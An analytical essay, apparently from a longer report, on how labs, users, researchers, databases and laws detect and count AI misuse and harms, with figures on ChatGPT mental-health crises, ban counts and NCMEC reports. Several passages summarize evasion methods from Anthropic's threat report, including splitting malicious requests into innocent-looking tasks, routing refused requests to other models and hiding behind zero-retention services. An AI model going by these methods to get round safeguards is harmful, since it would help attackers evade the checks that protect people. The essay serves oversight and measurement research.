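People outside a lab can report a harm that the lab has no category for. A woman who learns that her brother used a chatbot to pressure their mother over a will can complain without knowing whether any rule forbids it, and her complaint gives the lab its first recorded case. In the urn model, giving such reports even a small weight kept a neglected harm from disappearing. Outside reports also have gaps, because she has to find out about the chatbot, blame it at least partly and decide to tell someone.

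### What different people are in a position to notice

| Source of the report | What it can add to a detector's records | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Harm that builds up over weeks or happens away from the chatbot | Harm that the user enjoys, hides or does not recognize |
| Victims and relatives | Consequences for people who never used the chatbot | Cases in which they do not know that a chatbot was involved |
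| Researchers and testers | Failures in situations where the tester knows the right response | Conduct that nobody thought to test |
| Security companies and government agencies | Activity on other services and damage to organizations | Private harm to individuals |
| Journalists and courts | Detailed histories, sometimes with the lab's own records | Undramatic cases, and cases without evidence or a legal claim |

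Users complain quickly when a chatbot annoys them, but many like replies that may harm them. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and reinforced their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, which probably weakened its main check on flattery. Users in a small trial before the release seemed to like the new version, so OpenAI went ahead even though some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. Ratings alone would have made the update look like a success, but complaints followed at once, and OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

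Relatives can report what a user told nobody else. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), 29-year-old Sophie Rottenberg confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. She died in February 2025. The public knows about the conversations because her mother, Laura Reiley, found them and is a journalist. Giacomazzo's *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role* reports that Reiley has urged OpenAI to let researchers study the chats of users who have died. That research could include chats no family had read, but OpenAI would still have to learn which users had died.

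Labs also invite researchers to report ways around their safeguards, but the labs decide which kinds of reports they want. Anthropic runs a program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, for techniques that get Claude Fable 5 to help with forbidden cyber tasks. The classifiers that the program tests don't cover fraud and scams unrelated to hacking. Anthropic's draft scale for rating the reports starts with how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools. If the technique adds nothing, scoring stops and the report counts as informational. This is sensible for cyberattacks, but a similar rule would discard reports of most everyday harms, which rarely require AI.

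Independent testers choose what to test. Common Sense Media (2025), an American child-safety group, found that chatbots often failed to recognize when several symptoms together signaled a crisis. In October 2026 it rated ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five areas, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. The same month, Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, covered a report that the chatbot's alerts had not reached parents. A missing alert leaves the lab no flag to review, but a tester who set up the dangerous conversation knows that an alert should have arrived.

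Security partners mostly contribute evidence about organized attackers. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) cites a joint disclosure by Microsoft and OpenAI about hackers working for North Korea, Iran, Russia and China who had used ChatGPT for phishing. These partners protect companies and governments, so they would rarely come across misuse in private matters, such as a dispute over a will.

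### How OpenAI came to test for two more harms

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI announced that the standard safety tests for its future models would also cover emotional reliance on the chatbot and mental health emergencies other than suicide, such as psychosis and mania. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes its tests for suicide and self-harm as long-standing. The newly added harms are not misuse, but the case is unusually well documented and involves harms that the company's investigators had not been looking for.

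Some OpenAI staff had seen the risk years earlier. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) quotes Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, as saying that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." In 2020, OpenAI's technology powered Replika, an AI companion app, and some users said they relied on their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. Krueger tested how the model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

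The two New York Times reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. They found that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Evidence of the problem then arrived from several directions:

- **Autumn 2024:** A family sued Character.AI, another chatbot company, in a case that Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* compares to the later one against OpenAI.
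- **March 2025:** OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. In the same month, researchers from OpenAI and MIT published a study in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average.
- **May 2:** After the flattery episode, OpenAI acknowledged that the safety tests that could block a launch were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user." Its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its checks before release.
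- **June:** Hill described users who had lost touch with reality and asked how widespread the problem was, as Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, recounts.
- **August 4:** OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize delusion or emotional dependency. Landymore, writing for Futurism, noted that the company had given the same stock response to such reports for over a month.
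- **Late August:** The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) mentioned "recent heartbreaking cases" and explained that its first safeguards had prioritized acute self-harm over other kinds of distress.

This order of events does not show why OpenAI changed its tests, and OpenAI named no specific trigger in its October announcement. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company pieced the problem together from the MIT study, the April update and users' reports. The Raine lawsuit came after the August 4 admission, so it cannot have prompted it. PolitiFact reports that seven other parties sued in November, too late to have influenced the October decision.

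Outside reports appear to have helped prompt OpenAI to act on a harm that research had already pointed to. Hill and Valentino-DeVries explain that the MIT study led safety researchers to propose reminders to take a break during long sessions. Some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea lapsed until months later, after reports of severe effects on users. OpenAI introduced the reminders on August 4.

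The lawsuit also made public some monitoring data that a lab normally keeps private. According to the complaint, as summarized by Tech Policy Press, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Raine's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence. Courthouse News reports that the parents allege the last photograph he uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and says the chatbot told him more than 100 times to seek help, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

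If the complaint's figures are right, the detector flagged the danger repeatedly, and the main failure came afterward. In August 2025, OpenAI described human review for users who planned to hurt others but no equivalent for those who might hurt themselves. The score of 0% is a different kind of failure, a missed case that someone could identify only by knowing what happened next.

OpenAI later ran its new tests on the model it had been using in August. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the share of replies that did not break its policies:

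| Test | August model | October model |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health (new) | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance (new) | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm, user expresses intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

The two untested harms had the lowest August scores of all 13 categories. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its models were handling badly, so the first scores were likely to be low and do not show how the models perform in typical conversations. But the company greatly reduced these failures in less than two months, so technical difficulty was probably not the reason for the earlier neglect.

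### How common the crises were

The announcement estimated the share of users affected. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's safety team had analyzed a statistical sample of conversations, which doesn't depend on users complaining. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted the shares into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

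| What the conversations indicate | Share of weekly users | Approximate users |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so their numbers cannot be added together. The estimates describe signs in conversations, not diagnoses, and do not show whether the chatbot caused or worsened anything. Platformer notes that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. This annual figure for one age group cannot be compared directly with a weekly figure for users of all ages, but it shows that many people would bring such thoughts to any service of this size.

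OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change the results considerably, and the correction for labelers' errors shows how. Suppose 0.07% was the uncorrected share of users its system flagged, and the system catches half of the real cases. The true share would be 0.12% if the system wrongly flagged 0.01% of other users, but 0.04% if it wrongly flagged 0.05% of them. OpenAI did not publish the error rates readers would need to calculate the true share.

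Georgetown Law (2025) criticized OpenAI for not describing its method in detail, not committing to regular updates, and not explaining why it chose these categories and left out others, such as substance abuse. The last criticism is only partly fair. OpenAI explained that it began with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common and intense emergencies, and that its work on suicide already covered the most acute form of depression, but it gave no reason for omitting substance abuse. It also warned that future figures might not be comparable.

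In a passage that Raicu quotes, Steven Adler, who formerly led safety projects at OpenAI, wrote more generally that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. OpenAI used the subtitle of its announcement to report a 65–80% reduction in undesirable responses, not the number of people in crisis. Those responses are also difficult to judge, and the clinicians who rated them agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

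The new categories did not close the gap completely. In *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that most mental health evaluations had focused on emergencies, which left it unclear how models handled other conversations about mental health. The emergencies that had attracted attention in 2025 were easier to define and test than, for example, a slow withdrawal from friends.

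### How a case becomes an incident

The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital and three died. These cases can prove that the harm exists, but they don't show how often it is fatal, because the reporters had found some of the most serious cases, as reporters usually do. If the same 6% died among the 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania in a single week, there would be more than 33,000 deaths, which is not credible.

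Geography and personal contacts influence the selection too. The users whose stories the article tells lived in California, Maine, New York and Toronto. Yet by May 2025, ChatGPT adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones, according to an OpenAI statement that Raicu cites. The Decoder's *NYT reporter says ChatGPT is steering users who are losing touch* reports that ChatGPT repeatedly suggested that distressed users email Hill, so some users may have reached the press that way.

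Incident databases have these biases too because they draw on published reports. The largest is the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection that had more than 1,200 entries by October 2025. A case enters it only if someone publishes an account, someone submits that account, and an editor accepts it as an incident. Hoffmann notes that some entries combine related cases into one narrative, so a newspaper investigation of dozens of people can become a single entry.

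The database's website shows how software sorted 988 of the incidents into the seven risk domains of Slattery and colleagues' repository:

| Risk domain | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 283 | 29% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 261 | 26% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 219 | 22% |
| Misinformation | 109 | 11% |
| Privacy and security | 76 | 8% |
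| Human-computer interaction, and socioeconomic and environmental harms | about 40 | 4% |

The last row is the total minus the other five rows, assuming each incident has one domain. It includes overreliance on chatbots, lost jobs and the energy use of data centers. The contrast between the roughly 40 of 988 sorted incidents in this row and OpenAI's estimate of 1.2 million users a week with signs of heightened attachment is striking, even though the estimate is not a count of harmed people.

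The misuse domain is just as uneven. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for 193 of its incidents, and disinformation, surveillance and influence campaigns for 84. Only about six involve cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. Anthropic's study, by contrast, covered 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity in a single year. The two counts aren't directly comparable, since an account is not an incident and many of those users may have harmed nobody. Even so, the database makes AI-assisted hacking look very rare, and Anthropic's study provides no information about scams.

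In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) combined this database with a similar one, kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault, and coded up to two harms for each. Impersonation or identity theft appeared 108 times and political manipulation 95 times. Addiction and overreliance appeared once each. When an account did not establish whether anyone had been harmed, the researchers assumed the worst plausible outcome, so their counts include unconfirmed harms.

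They suspect that the public reports sensational and familiar subjects, such as deepfake impersonations, too often. Other harms rarely become incidents:

- People hide their unauthorized use of AI at work or in their studies.
- Companies have little reason to publicize problems they find while building or testing a model.
- Gradual harms, such as the devaluation of human creativity, have no single event to report. One of the two databases even requires an incident to be "sudden".

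Hoffmann makes the same point about gradual harm, using the effect of AI companions on human relationships as an example. Li and colleagues apparently finished before most of the coverage of chatbots and mental health, so a newer sample would probably contain more mental health cases, even if the harm had not become more common.

These collections do include harms that a lab's records lack. Most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the AI system, such as the subjects of fake pornography. Where researchers could identify the tool behind such images, it used an open model, so no lab's detector could have examined the request. The review also describes a harm that the researchers had not found in earlier taxonomies, which they named "overburdening ecosystems." They counted 26 incidents of it, including magazines that closed submissions because they received too many AI-written stories.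 Each submission is harmless by itself, so there would be no reason for a misuse detector to flag it.

### When a lab must tell a government

Laws that require labs to report cases, whether or not the press is interested, could correct some of these biases, but three of the main ones cover only severe events.

| Law | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | Incidents that directly or indirectly lead to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | Without undue delay; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days for a first report |
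| California's SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury caused by unauthorized access to model weights or by loss of control of a model; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Much the same events as in California, following amendments | 72 hours |

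California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Phishing, romance scams and influence campaigns normally fall far below that threshold. The espionage campaign in which Claude made many of its own decisions apparently did too. A death like Adam Raine's would not qualify either, because nobody alleges that it involved stolen weights or a model escaping control.

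The European threshold is much lower, since a single death or serious injury to health can be enough. The code of practice counts mental as well as physical health, so a psychotic episode could qualify. But the provider has to learn of the case and accept that its model contributed. In the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI disputes that its model did. The code suggests that providers look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. A case that journalists never hear about may therefore escape the legal duty as well.

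Nobody has measured what share of misuse falls below these thresholds. The 499 incidents give a rough indication, although they overrepresent dramatic cases. Li and colleagues coded only nine physical harms, five of them deaths. Some of the deepfake and privacy cases might count in Europe as breaches of fundamental rights, but hardly any of the 499 would meet the Californian definition. Pressuring one relative over a will would be very unlikely to meet either standard.

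Some narrower reporting duties cover everyday harm. American companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, no matter how small the case. A California law passed in 2025 requires operators of companion chatbots to report, from July 2027, how many times a year they referred users to crisis services. An operator makes a referral only when its system detects the danger, so the count will leave out people whose distress the system missed.

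## What lab transparency reports disclose and omit

The law requires labs to report only severe incidents and a few narrower harms, so most public information about other misuse comes from the labs' own reports. Threat reports describe selected operations in detail. Periodic reports give totals for six months or a year, such as how many accounts a lab banned, how many appeals it received and how much child abuse material it referred to NCMEC.

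With one well-documented case, a threat report can prove that a kind of misuse happens and describe how the people involved did it. It can't show how common the misuse is, because readers don't know how many cases the lab found but left out. A periodic count should include every ban, so it measures how much enforcement took place, but it doesn't show what the banned users were doing. Neither kind of document includes cases the lab missed.

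### Anthropic's September 2026 threat report

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It came out on September 10, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). The report has 44 cases in seven harm areas if each company accused of distillation (training its own models on Claude's output without permission) counts as one case.

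Ten of the cases concern surveillance and only one concerns scams, which supports Anthropic's warning that the cases "aren't typical misuse". The scam was a network of more than 20 dating apps that used Claude to play over 4,700 invented people, who chatted with at least 25,000 real people in two weeks. Anthropic included it for its scale and noted that the operators used no novel technique. Smaller frauds would rarely be included in a collection of notable and novel cases, even if there were thousands of them.

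The reason for a ban can also hide the kind of misuse. Each exchange on the dating apps looked like ordinary role-play, and Anthropic often catches such accounts through general checks for account abuse. In two other cases, scientists used Claude to design or redesign toxins. Anthropic's biological classifier let most of this work through because the classifier is meant to keep novices away from known weapons. The company banned both accounts for using Claude from countries it does not serve. A breakdown of bans by rule might therefore list the scam under account abuse and the toxin work under location.

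Conventional weapons are a new subject for these reports, although Anthropic's policy already prohibited weapons development. In four of the six cases, people used Claude to develop software for the weapons themselves, and in the other two they used it for procurement or intelligence gathering. Anthropic has since launched classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development, so its next report may contain more weapons cases even if the number of people attempting such work doesn't increase.

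Anthropic discloses some failures. Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but it was less consistent when the developer split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks. In one Chinese state surveillance case, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened. These details help explain how safeguards fail, but they come only from operations that Anthropic eventually caught.

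For each of the nine influence operations, Anthropic explains how it found the activity. Two investigations began with outside tips, one from researchers who track the Russian mercenary force Wagner and one from OpenAI. The other seven began with Anthropic's own detectors or investigators. Readers can't use these cases for capture–recapture, with the tips as one of the two lists, because they can't measure the overlap between the lists. A tip about an account that Anthropic had already banned would not have started a new investigation, so it would not appear among the published cases. Readers would need to know how many tips Anthropic received and how many were about accounts it had already caught.

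The closest thing to a defined sample is Anthropic's search of 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. The search found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic could repeat this search and compare the results, which it can't do with a selection of notable cases. It hasn't disclosed how many of the 35 had potential for harm or how many accounts the search covered.

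### No misuse found on the strongest models

Only one of the cases, a distillation case, involved Anthropic's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes. In its section on cyber operations, the company reports that it found no malicious activity on these models, but it does not claim that none occurred.

The strength of this finding depends on coverage, the share of misuse cases that Anthropic detects. Anthropic does not give this figure. If every case has the same chance of detection, the chance of finding none of *n* cases is (1 − coverage)^*n*. For example, if five people misused these models, Anthropic would find none of them 59% of the time with 10% coverage and 3% of the time with 50% coverage.

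The report does give a reason to expect little cyber misuse: safeguards on these models greatly reduce their ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. Two cases support this. The Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up when the safeguards degraded the results, and switched to an older Claude model and another American lab's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu in mammals used only two of Anthropic's weakest models because classifiers blocked such work on the stronger ones.

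Few cases would also be expected because the general public cannot use the Mythos models and Fable 5 launched partway through the period. Coverage may also have been better than usual, since in June Anthropic began requiring 30 days' data retention for its strongest models.

But strong safeguards can move misuse to other models without preventing it, so a model's record may look clean because would-be misusers went elsewhere. One platform served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Anthropic's classifier blocked the platform's requests for help with a grant application proposing to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The platform's developer then arranged for a competitor's model to answer requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days, and users continued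 to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention.

### Different labs, different harms

The labs' threat reports vary considerably in subject. The table gives case counts for three reports from 2026, including the February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).

| Harm area | Anthropic, September | OpenAI, February | Google, February |
|---|---|---|---|
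| Hacking and malware | 6 | None | Main subject |
| Influence operations | 9 | 4 | Covered |
| Surveillance or targeting of individuals | 10 | 1, and part of another | Covered as preparation for hacking |
| Scams and fraud | 1 | 2 | Not a headline topic |
| Biological misuse | 5 | None | Not a headline topic |
| Conventional weapons | 6 | None | Not a headline topic |
| Distillation | 7 companies | None | Covered |

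Editorial choice explains part of the difference. OpenAI's June threat report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), covers only two groups of accounts, both probably from China. Its omission of scams does not mean that scammers have stopped using ChatGPT since February. OpenAI's February report omits distillation, although Anthropic notes that OpenAI has drawn attention to the practice since early 2025.

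The misuse a lab can see also depends on what its products do. OpenAI reported that scammers used ChatGPT to make a fake membership card for the New York State Bar Association. Claude does not generate images, so a propagandist in Bangladesh who used it to write 1,500 image prompts probably took them to another company's model, where Anthropic would not see the resulting images.

The labs' users differ less than the table suggests. Anthropic found a Kenyan influence operation among its users because OpenAI had shared a tip about a repeat offender on ChatGPT.

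Google also has sources of evidence that the other two lack. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Gemini, the group's own research and the work of Mandiant, a Google company that organizations hire after they are hacked. Mandiant can see attacks that used any company's model, or no model at all. But someone who lost their savings to a romance scam would have no reason to contact Mandiant, so its involvement would tilt Google's reports toward hacking even if most of Gemini's users were scammers.

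Such differences can lead labs to opposite impressions of the same period. In November 2025, Anthropic described the espionage campaign in which Claude did much of the work. Three months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that it had found a tool advertising autonomous agents to criminals but had not yet seen evidence of such capabilities in real use. Both may have accurately described what they could see, but people who read only one of the reports would have had very different ideas of how far attackers had got, depending on which one they read.

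### Anthropic's ban counts

The periodic figures have the opposite weakness, since they cover everything in almost no detail. Anthropic (2025) counted 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024, and in August 2025 it reported a fall to 690,000 (Anthropic, 2025). The next two rows of the table come from the January 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026) and the July edition (Anthropic, 2026).

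| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The last column, calculated from the others, is the most useful. The number of appeals per ban hardly changed between the last two periods, but the share that succeeded tripled. The extra bans may have included more mistakes, or Anthropic may have become more willing to reverse bans. If bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as those that were appealed, about 1.2 million of the 11.4 million bans would be mistakes. That estimate is probably too high, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal, but the 42,000 reversals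 likely undercount the mistakes.

Anthropic does not explain the eightfold rise in bans. The largest account networks in the threat report, Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts and Moonshot's 5,380, add up to less than 0.1% of the 11.4 million bans.

The definition may have changed too. In August 2025, Anthropic described bans as a response to breaches of its usage policy. By January 2026, it also listed breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. Either the count grew to include more kinds of ban, or Anthropic was describing the same practice more fully. Readers can't tell which, so they can't know whether the 690,000 and 1.45 million figures measure the same thing.

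### Child safety referrals

Anthropic's figures for child abuse material are easier to interpret because the latest edition separates them by detection method. The company reported 613 pieces of content to NCMEC in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second, then sent 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. Matching against known images produced 12,614 of those reports, about 20 times the total from a year earlier, when matching was the only method that Anthropic described. A new classifier for images that are not in any database produced 2,018, so it does not explain most of the increase.

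More uploads, wider scanning or the switch from counting pieces of content to counting reports could still explain much of that growth. The three published categories also fall 254 short of the total. Even so, a simple split by method is enough to rule out the new classifier as the main cause.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC for the same six months, more than eight times Anthropic's number. The page doesn't give the number of uploads or users, so readers can't calculate which service has the higher rate.

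Counting rules can exaggerate a trend, as they do in OpenAI's earlier figures. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025), OpenAI sent 947 reports covering 3,252 pieces of content in the first half of 2024, and 75,027 reports covering 74,559 pieces in the first half of 2025. The number of reports rose 79-fold but the amount of content only 23-fold, because the average report covered more than three items in the first period and about one in the second. OpenAI also explains that several reports can concern the same user or item and that follow-up reports count separately. Google publishes its number of reports to NCMEC without stating how many relate to AI.

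### What readers can and cannot check

The table compares the labs' regular publications with the enforcement figures that Meta publishes for Facebook and Instagram.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total for comparison | None | None | None in its threat reports | Content views, for most categories |
| How it found cases | By method, for child safety only | By method, in its EU report | General list of sources | Share found before users reported it |
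| Errors | Overturned bans, not split by harm | EU law requires error rates | None in its threat reports | Restored content, by category |
| Excluded traffic | Limits child safety scanning to its own services | Lists covered services in its EU report | Not described | States that some surfaces and languages are missing |
| Changes in detection | Visible mainly from changed wording | General warning about changed methods | General mention of improved classifiers | Published corrections and adjustments |

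The most detailed figures exist because the EU's Digital Services Act requires them. Companies must publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, among other things, according to the European Commission. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says the company sorts its actions by type of violation, detection method and penalty, and adds a description for violations that fit none of the standard labels. Such an "other" category is one of the few places in these reports where a new harm could appear.

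The EU reports cover only part of the labs' business. OpenAI's report applies to users in the EU and lists ChatGPT, its search function, custom chatbots, a developer forum and the first version of the video generator Sora, but not the API. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the Claude.ai features that fall under the law, from May to December 2025.

OpenAI's counting rules also affect how to read its figures. If it removes an item and closes the account, it counts two actions, and it includes warnings in its count of suspensions. It sorts outside complaints by the category the complainant chose, even when its reviewers decide that the content broke a different rule. A complaint about someone being pressured over a will would therefore appear under whichever category the sender thought closest.

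A published count of complaints also doesn't show whether the complaint system works. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) tested OpenAI's system using an account posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin. Its researchers held two conversations with ChatGPT, about self-harm and eating disorders, and reported harmful replies through the form for EU users. CCDH published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. This works like a seeded test of the channel for outside reports. Twenty reports from one account are a small sample, and OpenAI may have recorded complaints that it did not answer. But a lab could easily run a larger version and publish the outcome.

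### Disclosures that would let readers judge coverage

To judge coverage, readers need information about the search as well as about the cases it found.

| Disclosure | What readers could learn | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations and accounts checked for each harm | Whether a higher count means a higher rate | Little, if the lab already records it |
| Source of each case, including tips about accounts already caught | How much detectors and outsiders overlap | Privacy, when there are few cases |
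| Sensitivity for each harm and language, with the type of test cases | How many cases a detector probably misses | Attackers could look for the weakest detector |
| Share of traffic that each detector cannot check | How much misuse may be out of reach | Attackers could move to that traffic |
| Dates of changes to detectors, thresholds and definitions, with before-and-after tests | Whether a rise reflects better detection | Attackers could learn about a new detector |
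| Prevalence from random samples, with margins of error | How far the detectors' counts are from the truth | Cost |
| Harmful cases that fit no category | Whether the taxonomy is falling behind | Cost of open-ended review |

Labs can reasonably withhold details that might help attackers. Anthropic keeps the number of clusters in its search tool secret for this reason. Its September report describes an AI company that sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the model's reasoning, and then built a larger attack on the techniques that worked. A list of weak detectors would help attackers like this one.

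But the same case shows that serious attackers can measure a lab's safeguards themselves. They would learn much less from an average sensitivity for fraud, published a year late, than from 12,000 trials. The platform for life scientists had also already found a zero data retention service to hide its activity. Keeping the size of such blind spots secret mostly protects against less capable offenders. A lab could publish broad ranges, combine the figures for similar detectors and delay publication until it has replaced those detectors.

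Privacy is a stronger reason for withholding details of individual cases than for withholding totals. Anthropic left out the countries and institutions in its five biology cases because naming the scientists or their labs could expose them to harm, and it does not accuse them of intending harm. Totals would rarely identify anyone unless a category had only a handful of cases, and an AI company could merge such small categories.

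Anthropic completed the EU's templates to the extent "reasonably practicable" and notes that their format doesn't always suit a service like Claude.ai. Random sampling takes a lot of work when harms are rare, but a dated list of changes to detectors should take very little, and it would have made the eightfold rise in bans much easier to interpret.

### What an outside check of Meta's figures covered

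Readers also have to trust that a lab calculated its published figures correctly. Meta had the accounting firm Ernst & Young examine its enforcement metrics for the last quarter of 2021, including prevalence, content acted on, the proactive rate, appeals and restored content. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* contains the auditors' conclusion that the company's internal controls were suitably designed and that its figures were fairly stated in all material respects.

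They did not assess Meta's rules or how well the company identified, labeled and acted on content that broke them. They also gave no opinion on the appendix explaining Meta's methods. According to that appendix, at least two people label each sampled item, a third settles disagreements, and the sample comes from surfaces that account for more than 90% of views.

Suppose Meta's reviewers label 10,000 sampled views and mark five as hate speech. An auditor can confirm that this is 0.05% and that nobody altered the records. If the reviewers missed another five, the true figure is 0.10%, but the published figure would still pass the audit. A figure based on a definition that left out half of what users consider hateful would also pass. The auditors caution that different acceptable measurement techniques can produce materially different results.

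The examination still makes invented or miscalculated figures less likely, and the figures it covered are detailed enough to be informative. Facebook acted on 1.2 billion pieces of spam that quarter and restored 54.1 million, but users appealed only 21,600 times. Appeals could therefore have prompted at most one in 2,500 of the restorations. A lab that published only appeals, as Anthropic does for its bans, could be leaving out nearly all the mistakes it had corrected. Meta also published no prevalence figures for four of Facebook's 14 categories, including child sexual exploitation, and an audit of the arithmetic cannot fill those gaps.

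Outside checks of at least one chatbot will soon be compulsory. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT in the Digital Services Act's strictest tier (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). OpenAI has four months to meet the additional duties, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA*. It must assess a range of risks, including those to minors, elections and users' physical and mental well-being, which is a much broader task than looking for users who break its rules.

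Services in this tier also need yearly independent audits. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) found that the share of positive opinions in these audits rose from 72% to 79% in their second year. A positive opinion means that a company met its legal obligations, not that it found most of the harm on its service. To test whether it did, an auditor would have to draw conversations at random, have people label them without seeing the lab's flags, and let the labelers describe harms the lab has no category for.
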